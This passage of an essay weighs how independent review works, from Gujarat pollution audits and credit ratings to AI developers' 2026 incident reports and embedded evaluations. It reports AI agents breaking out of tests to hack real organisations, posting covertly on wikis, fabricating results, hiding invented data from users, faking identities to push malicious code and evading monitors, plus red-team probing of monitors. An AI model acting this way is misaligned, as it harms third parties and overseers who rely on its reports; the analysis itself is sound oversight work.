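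Credit ratings are harder to interpret. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for rating how safe bonds were. In 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, four years after its rival Moody's did, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). The published version of the study (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once issuers paid. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

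The stake seems to have raised ratings here, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate at predicting default after they switched to charging issuers. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too low. Comparing two agencies can't settle whether they were, because neither agency is a neutral benchmark, so defaults are a better test.

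Investors can also have a stake in a rating, because those who already own a company's bonds gain from a high one and those who have bet against the company gain from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants gave ratings that favoured their client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Changing who pays for ratings may therefore replace one stake with another. The Gujarat fund avoided this problem because it gained nothing from a high or a low reading.

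### Experts who don't know who hired them

Paying a reviewer from a neutral source may not be enough to prevent bias if she knows whose side she is on. In the company-sale experiment, even agents paid a flat fee favoured their principals.

*Blinding* removes that knowledge. An intermediary hires the expert and passes on the file without revealing who asked for the opinion. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed this for American courts, and in 2012 he and David Yokum found that mock jurors considered blinded experts more credible. They didn't test whether blinding made the experts more accurate. The forensic experiment gives a better reason to expect that it would, because experts who don't know which side they are working for can't lean towards it.

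A lawyer could still ask several blinded experts and use only the answer she liked. If she consults four unbiased experts, each with an even chance of favouring her client, she has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable opinion. Blinding therefore works properly only if she must also disclose how many experts she asked and what they concluded.

Blinding reviewers to the client's identity is also impractical when the evidence reveals it. An auditor inspecting a dye factory knows whose factory it is. But a laboratory can analyse numbered water samples without knowing where they came from, so an organisation can sometimes blind part of a review even when it can't blind all of it.

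### Access to information

Even an independent reviewer may depend on the reviewed organisation for information. Auditors in Gujarat could take samples themselves, but they arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The back-checkers came unannounced. (In the factory audits, surprise visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.)

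Risk estimates are harder to check than chimney emissions. If the company gives a reviewer only the ammonia engineer's final list of sites, he will confirm her arithmetic and approve the estimate. Even a reviewer paid from a central fund needs the records of the sites she excluded, and needs to know that those records exist.

People can also be less willing to share information with an independent reviewer. A company may tell more to a rating agency it has hired than to one working for investors. This may explain why default predictions improved after 1974, though the agencies may also have spent their new income on better analysis. If companies do share less with reviewers they haven't hired, a regulator that takes the choice of reviewer away from a company should also give the reviewer a legal right to see the company's records.

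### Repeat business and expertise

Organisations often rotate reviewers to keep them from getting too close to the people they review. In the factory audits, teams recorded 4 per cent fewer violations when they included somebody who had audited the factory before, even after the analysis accounted for factories improving between audits. Returning auditors may have become too friendly with the managers or looked in the same places as last time.

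Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but false reporting was still widespread. Each new firm had the same reason to please the plant as the last, and a lenient firm could find work elsewhere. The hope of future work can even encourage accuracy if the reviewed party doesn't control who gets that work. More auditors wanted to join Gujarat's new system than it needed, and those who got in may have expected to lose their place if back-checks exposed false reporting.

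The factory study suggests that general auditing skill may matter more than familiarity with the site, which would weaken the usual objection to rotation, that a newcomer knows less. Teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house training course their best-trained member had completed. Experience at the auditing company also helped, though each additional year helped less. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors keep their training and experience when they move to a new factory.

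This is less reassuring for complicated organisations. Any certified auditor in Gujarat could measure the same standard list of pollutants, whereas a financial auditor has to spend time learning a client's books. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers for longer than a year. A longer assignment preserves expertise but gives the reviewer more time to adopt the client's point of view, and the Gujarat experiment did not test that trade-off.

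### The conditions under which review worked

Six features of the new system in Gujarat plausibly contributed to its success:

1. The plant could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor.
2. The auditor's fee covered the cost of the work and did not depend on a favourable result.
3. The auditor could measure the pollution directly.
4. Somebody independent of both the plant and the auditor repeated a random sample of the measurements.
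5. Inaccurate auditors earned less or risked losing future work.
6. The regulator could punish plants on the evidence it received.

The experiment does not show that all six conditions are necessary, or that they would keep working. The back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors after a few years. Outside Gujarat, the emissions tests give the most direct support to the first condition, while the evidence on payment alone is weaker and partly contradictory.

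The sixth condition probably matters more for plants' behaviour than for auditors' honesty. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off utilities to about 10 per cent of the plants. Its harshest penalties, closure notices and disconnections, followed over 70 per cent of readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10 per cent of readings up to one and a half times the limit. This would explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

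More scrutiny may achieve less when a penalty is unlikely. In a parallel experiment, the researchers roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. According to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the study's funders, inspectors then cited plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because an inspection was still several steps from a sanction. The estimate was imprecise, though, so the extra inspections may have reduced pollution modestly.

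The new audit system made reports more accurate but did not make the regulator's records more complete. In each year of the experiment, between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group submitted no audit, although the regulator could close an eligible plant for failing to submit one. Some of these plants had shut down or did not think the rule applied to them. But under the old system, some of the dirtiest plants seem to have submitted nothing, and back-checking the submitted audits could not make up for the missing ones.

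## How complete are AI developers' reports on their own systems?

In Gujarat, a back-checker could visit a plant and measure its smoke herself. But AI developers train and test their models on their own computers, so outsiders usually learn of a failure only if the developer announces it or the failure leaves traces on somebody else's system. Outsiders learned of failures in both ways several times in 2026.

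A failure can be missing from the public record because the developer never looked for it, looked but didn't find it, or found it and told nobody outside the company. A duty to report addresses only the last of these, because a developer can't report a failure it hasn't detected.

### Company filings and news reports

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be sued for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these warnings with AI incidents recorded in three public databases. It covered 9,001 incidents since 2016 and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved.

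The researchers sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. For each incident, they checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk in its filings beforehand, and whether it did so in its next regular filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned the type of risk in the chatbot case both before and after the incident, but it never mentioned the type in the Turkish case.

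Only 1,901 of the incidents involved a company with filings on both sides of the event:

| When the filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7 per cent. That figure covers only securities filings, so a company that described a failure on its website but not to the SEC is counted as not reporting it. A company may also omit an incident without concealing it, because the legal test for disclosure is whether the information matters to investors. One misleading search result, for example, may make no difference to Alphabet's share price. This focus on investors probably explains why the filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent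 of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

The matching is also generous to the companies, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never mentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but this may reflect broader warnings rather than greater candour. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to list that risk whether or not they were much exposed to it, and the warnings became less predictive of later breaches.

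The study has two larger limits as a measure of how much developers leave out. It excludes private companies such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The databases also rest largely on news reports, so the study measures how much of the public record companies repeat to their investors and can't show how much they keep out of that record.

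### What Anthropic's first search missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had gained access to the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, which together made up three incidents. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured.

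The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review, so they had probably gone undetected for months because nobody was looking. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

This also shows why the databases are a poor second count of incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in one of the three databases, with an AI-generated summary, and it describes the same three organisations. If Anthropic had said nothing, there would probably have been no news reports and no entry, so comparing Anthropic's list with the database would not have revealed the omission.

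Anthropic's search was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents.

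Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. A search that catches only half of such incidents would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all four (0.5⁴), so this one probably catches most incidents like these. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it ran the search, and the first pass would have discarded any failure that left no sign of internet access.

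The July report was also wrong about causes. Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated. The later assessment withdrew this explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, much as people do in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

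In July, Anthropic had also been encouraged that its newest model stopped when it identified its target as real. When staff later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been chance.

Both mistakes made the models look safer than they did after more analysis, as a motivated bias would. But two mistakes are weak evidence of a pattern, and Anthropic's explanation that it was in a hurry to disclose is plausible. Deliberate slanting seems less likely, because Anthropic was already discussing an outside review that would include all the transcripts.

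### What OpenAI noticed and what it published

OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research work, where the attack took place. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened.

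Failure to look explains only part of the delay, because people elsewhere in OpenAI had seen warning signs. In May an internal team noticed agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) using the internet without permission. In June a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but the on-call team advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July staff found and repaired a more serious compromise, then resumed testing. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own models on 20 July. Axios reported the earlier signals under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Like the hospital staff who mistook harm for a side effect, OpenAI's staff had the evidence but did not recognise its importance. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response.

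Accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack differ. Martin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face informed it weeks later. According to OpenAI's timeline, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible, so the announcement may have helped OpenAI's investigators.

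The clearest example of a developer not disclosing an incident came to light in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed its agents' part in the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

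OpenAI may sincerely have thought the wiki posts added nothing new. But it decided what its own reports would cover, as the ammonia company did with its 50-kilogram threshold, and the people who ran the wiki would probably have decided differently.

Within days, the Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the agents had used more than 10 other websites for unauthorised communication, though this did not amount to hacking. Fortune (2026) put the number at 12. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI had failed to look for the activity on these sites, failed to find it or decided not to mention it.

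American law did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. The European Union's AI Act may cover them, and OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report. A developer can therefore tell a regulator about an incident without telling the public.

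The misbehaviour also seems to have begun earlier than OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests. OpenAI's timeline starts on 20 April, but *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites an independent laboratory's finding that agents were already probing public data providers for weaknesses in March, when ordinary attempts to retrieve data had failed. The two dates don't conflict, because OpenAI was tracing the origins of one attack and the laboratory was studying a different kind of behaviour. But anyone who used OpenAI's timeline to date the start of the wider problem would be wrong by weeks.

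Outsiders found most of these cases because the agents had written on public pages or sent requests to other people's computers. They can't see misbehavior that stays entirely inside a developer's systems, and even the developer may detect it only by luck. A commentary on OpenAI's disclosures in the AI blog thezvi points out that people noticed some models had left their test environments because the models left largely to announce that they had finished a task. Models that left for other reasons may not have announced it.

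### Six cases, 44 cases or tens of thousands?

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *Misalignment* means behaviour that departs from what people intended. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered at least three of the cases on 25 May, 114 days before it published them. OpenAI now plans to publish reports sooner, even if it has not finished fixing the problem.

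Under the framework, an incident can qualify for publication even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern. This is a wider scope than most of the industries in earlier sections adopted voluntarily. But OpenAI said the six reports did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The count of six also depends partly on how a case is defined, since one case covered 27 separate summaries in which a model had inserted unrelated instructions.

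Soon afterwards, Mother Jones relayed a report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got around monitors and other safeguards. Comparing the six disclosures with this total wouldn't give a meaningful disclosure rate. The total comes from unnamed sources, covers two companies and includes behaviour that the companies encourage in internal safety tests. Most of the incidents have no known harmful effects. A large number of unpublished test results doesn't show that a company is hiding real-world failures.

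Outsiders can read OpenAI's criteria for publishing a case, but they can't apply them to cases they haven't seen. Some of the unpublished incidents may be as informative as the six published ones, and only the companies can check.

METR had more access, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models between February and March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents had fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. The report was published in May, so the public could read about this kind of behaviour two months before the attack on Hugging Face. However, the developers also supplied much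 of the information, so the count depends partly on what they had recorded and chose to share, unlike the back-checks of Gujarat's chimneys.

These counts can't show how often models misbehave because they leave out how many chances the models had to do so. A report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does include such a figure. In July the institute ran cybersecurity tests on agents built from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent created fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but he refused.

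Ten runs out of 122 is 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate for tests like these was probably between about 4 and 15 per cent. This estimate is imprecise but useful. If a newer model took unsanctioned actions in only 2 of another 122 comparable runs, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the improvement. Nobody could draw a similar conclusion if OpenAI published two reports next year instead of six.

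Anthropic's July report also gave a total, but comparing its incident rate with the institute's is misleading. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, which looks nearly 2,000 times better than the institute's result. But Anthropic's total included every run in which it thought Claude *could* have had internet access, whereas the institute had deliberately given its agents access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Including runs in which nothing could have gone wrong lowers the rate. The institute also counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted break-ins.

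The institute was not entirely neutral, because the actions took place in its own tests on the live internet. But it doesn't sell the models, so it gains much less from reporting a low rate than a developer would.

### Developers' own risk ratings

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested the model and how dangerous they think it is. A developer that finds a model dangerous may have to delay it or restrict its use, so it has an incentive to rate the danger as low. Banks test their value-at-risk estimates against trading results every working day, but the estimate of danger in a system card may go untested until something goes badly wrong.

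The Claude incidents provided one such test. Earlier system cards had reported milder forms of the same behaviour. For instance, one model had made excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real.

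After the incidents, staff built an exercise of that kind, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Even a handful of runs before release would almost certainly have exposed the problem, so the original audits seem to have failed because nobody had thought of the right test, not because the developer withheld what it found. A developer could have a motive for not thinking of harder tests, but one omission can't establish that.

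Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because, in a related test, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as earlier models did.

Anthropic also rated the behaviour in its three main incidents from less to more concerning, and described these ratings as subjective. Mythos 5 received the most concerning ratings. To its credit, Anthropic published the transcript of that incident, so others can judge it for themselves. But one system card that missed a serious problem doesn't prove that system cards generally understate risk. Showing that would require comparing many ratings with later events, including ratings that turned out to be too high.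 METR's *Featured Research* lists several reviews of developers' own risk assessments, for which METR accepts no payment, and these could eventually provide some of the evidence.

### Do developers play the danger down or up?

Critics accuse developers of understating danger to keep selling their models. Mother Jones points to developers' government contracts and quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who wants to reduce the incentives to keep developing AI in a race for profit and geopolitical advantage. The 2026 record gives this accusation some support, since OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki and Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was too mild.

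In the developers' defence, Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, when it could probably have fixed the configuration and said nothing. OpenAI published its six cases with a statement that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. A company that only wanted to reassure customers would be unlikely to say this.

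Others accuse developers of the opposite, exaggerating the danger. Warnings about a model can make it sound powerful, and strict rules may burden a small competitor more than a large company with its own lawyers. Openness can also be good for business. Financial Express presented OpenAI's reports as part of the company's preparations for a delayed stock-market flotation. But none of these motives shows that a particular warning is false. The attack on Hugging Face was real, and Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI did. A developer that only wanted to frighten people would also have had little reason to leave out 17,000 posts by its own agents.

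Both accusations can be true, because a developer can gain from alarm about AI in general while playing down the faults of its own models. An account of a particular break-in mainly harms the company responsible, whereas a warning about the whole industry also affects its competitors. To test this, researchers could ask staff at several developers to rate the same anonymous incidents, after telling a randomly chosen half of the staff that their own company's model was responsible. As in the forensic experiment, any difference between the two groups' ratings would come from having a stake in the result.

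The corrections made in 2026 mostly added incidents or made known ones look worse, which suggests that developers' early accounts tended to be too reassuring. But this evidence is one-sided, because journalists and researchers were looking for incidents that developers had left out, and that kind of search can't find exaggerated ones. To find those, somebody would have to check the published cases, such as OpenAI's six, against the full transcripts.

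## Does independent review work when reporting is voluntary?

A reviewer with the full transcripts of OpenAI's six published cases could check whether OpenAI had described them accurately, but she would also need to search transcripts OpenAI hadn't picked to find out how many similar cases it had left out. She can't measure a past incident again the way an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, so she depends on records, and under voluntary reporting the organisation decides which records she sees.

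Suppose the ammonia company had 50 leaks last year and published reports on ten, but three of the reports understated how much gas escaped. A reviewer compares the ten reports with the maintenance sheets and corrects the three. The share of reports that are accurate rises from 70 to 100 per cent, but the share of leaks reported stays at 20 per cent. Readers may end up worse informed than before the review if they take her signature to mean that there were only ten leaks.

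Suppose the company also lets her read a random tenth of its sensor logs. If the 40 unreported leaks are scattered at random through the logs, she has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of seeing none of them (0.9⁴⁰), and she can use the number she sees to estimate the rest. If the company chooses which tenth she reads, it can choose one without any unreported leaks, which would make her estimate worthless. In either case, she learns nothing about leaks that the sensors missed.

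### Which conditions survive?

The table lists six conditions for effective review, most of them from the Gujarat experiment, and whether each would hold if the organisation could set the review's scope or withdraw.

| Condition | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else selects the reviewer | No | The organisation can wait for a reviewer it likes and turn down the others. |
| Someone else pays | Yes | A charity or a shared fund can pay, though the reviewer still needs permission to start. |
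| Access to raw records | Only by consent | The organisation can agree to random sampling, but it can also refuse the records that matter most. |
| Repeat measurement | Partly | Outsiders can retest a product on sale. They need the organisation's help to re-create a past incident. |
| Freedom to publish | Partly | A contract can protect it, but the organisation can decline to sign another. |
| Consequences for bad results | Weakly | A critical report may embarrass the organisation or alert a regulator, but the reviewer can't impose a penalty. |

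An organisation's freedom to withdraw from a review also weakens the conditions that a contract protects, because a reviewer who needs to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. The auditors in Gujarat's new system didn't have this incentive, since their future work didn't depend on the plants.

### Voluntary schemes outside AI

For years, the American chemical industry tried self-regulation without outside review. In the late 1980s, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of practice on safety and pollution that was not required by law. At first, no outsider certified that members were following the code, and the association did not punish those that fell short. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and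 found that the members had improved their environmental performance no faster, and possibly more slowly.

The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s. King and Lenox's data stop in the 1990s, so they can't show whether certification helped. Certification alone may not have fixed the problem, because it covered a company's management system, such as its procedures for identifying hazards. An outsider could approve those procedures without measuring anything the company released.

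The results were slightly more encouraging for polluters that reported their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency, but there was strong evidence of improvement only for plants with clean records. Voluntary reporting may therefore be least effective for the organisations that most need correcting.

Some voluntary inspection schemes have lasted. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV, now a large safety-inspection organisation. This history doesn't show how many explosions the inspections prevented. But boiler explosions are hard to leave out of the records, and an association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money if it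 misses a crack and the boiler explodes. Most voluntary reviewers don't have that incentive to be careful.

### Reviewing a published argument

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave outsiders an unusual amount to review in 2025 when it published a *safety case* for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and enough awareness of its own situation. It used test results to argue that the model did not have both.

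*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what six outside reviewers found after about four person-months of work. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or specified whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that people might attach to it. It said the case covered internal use, but not whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

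The reviewers also disputed the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported it with a short analogy to human employees, whom ordinary oversight supposedly prevents from doing severe harm. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents: in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither accident was sabotage, and the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change can do enormous damage after passing ordinary checks, so a hostile model might not have to stay hidden for long.

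The reviewers did all this with little help from DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. This was possible because an expert can notice a missing definition by reading the argument. Reading a list of incidents doesn't reveal which ones were left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a kind of outside assessment that checks a developer's own risk assessment for accuracy and completeness. The completeness of a risk assessment is much easier to check than that of an incident list.

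Even so, the review could cover only what DeepMind had published. The reviewers could not find out whether DeepMind had done the hazard analysis that engineers would expect behind a safety case, or whether it had used the case to decide if it should release the model. They praised the case as more explicit than most developers' public safety arguments. Being explicit also gave them more to criticise, so another developer might conclude that a vaguer document would be safer to publish.

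### Reviewers inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, outsiders work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The exercise exposed several previously unknown weaknesses. Although one person tested only some of the monitoring systems, the result is good evidence that an invited reviewer can find faults the host has missed.

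METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had a harder job at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators at first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back, for a total of six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

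That investigation examined an attack that was already public, so it could improve the account of a known incident but was poorly suited to finding unknown ones. The best sign that outside review can also make reporting more complete is that Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in while gathering material for METR. The prospect of METR's visit gave them a reason to go back for records they had missed.

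### Who chooses the reviewer?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the company's partner. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years.

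Accenture had already run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Part of Accenture's role is to persuade other companies to adopt Anthropic's tools, and a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt those sales. When NPR asked about the potential conflict for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Accenture referred the reporters to press releases that didn't address it, and Anthropic did not reply.

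On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes three minimum conditions from the letter: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should do no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business.

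Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In the factory audits described earlier, who paid the auditor made a modest difference when the factory couldn't choose the auditor. The fee may therefore be less of a concern here than that Anthropic chose its reviewer and that Accenture has other income to protect. Koivula and Tlaie warn about such arrangements with the standard example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. That case isn't evidence that Accenture's evaluators, who come from its specialist AI business, Faculty, have softened their findings. Their reports will be easier to judge once there are some to compare with METR's.

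Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which says it takes no funding from AI companies and would use its own money. But METR still has ties to them. It has disclosed that it relies on developers for access to unreleased models and free computing power, which gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with theirs. Like the flat-fee agents in the company-sale experiment, METR may not be neutral even though it gains nothing from a particular answer. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise to do the job will probably have come into contact with the companies.

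### What OpenAI lets its reviewers see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. The terms of these pilots show how much of the table above applies in practice.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. The staff will accept no payment, but OpenAI must approve each of them and will decide whether to grant any request for further access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. It has also barred Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The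 full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement does not give it employee-like access.

Apollo has a larger team and more time, with six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The restrictions on its contact with staff matter more for how complete its review is. OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo may speak to. If anybody else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, whose group helped expose the agents' posts on the German wiki, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

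According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it, such as an engineer's mention of an undisclosed incident, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This right to describe a review's limits is a useful partial remedy. If Transluce asks for 20 sets of records and receives 12, it can tell readers about the other eight. But it can't ask for records it doesn't know exist, and readers can't easily tell a harmless gap from an important one.

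METR's pilot comes closest to solving the completeness problem, though only for part of OpenAI's work. It will examine OpenAI's largest training run in which a model learns by trial and error. Within the access agreed for that run, METR will set its own priorities and can sample the records, much as the ammonia reviewer did with a random tenth of the logs. If METR found misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors had missed, it could estimate how much they were missing in that run, but it couldn't safely apply the estimate to the rest of the company.

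Goodfire's pilot looks more like technical help, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although some will be published. The commentary in thezvi welcomes all four choices but points out that none of the pilots will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. It considers such checks the main purpose of embedded evaluators.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company has agreed in principle to a broader assessment by Transluce in early 2027, so the narrow scope may be temporary.

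Lack of time can limit a review even when the contract is generous. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio cut back its testing and disclosed that lack of time was the reason.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

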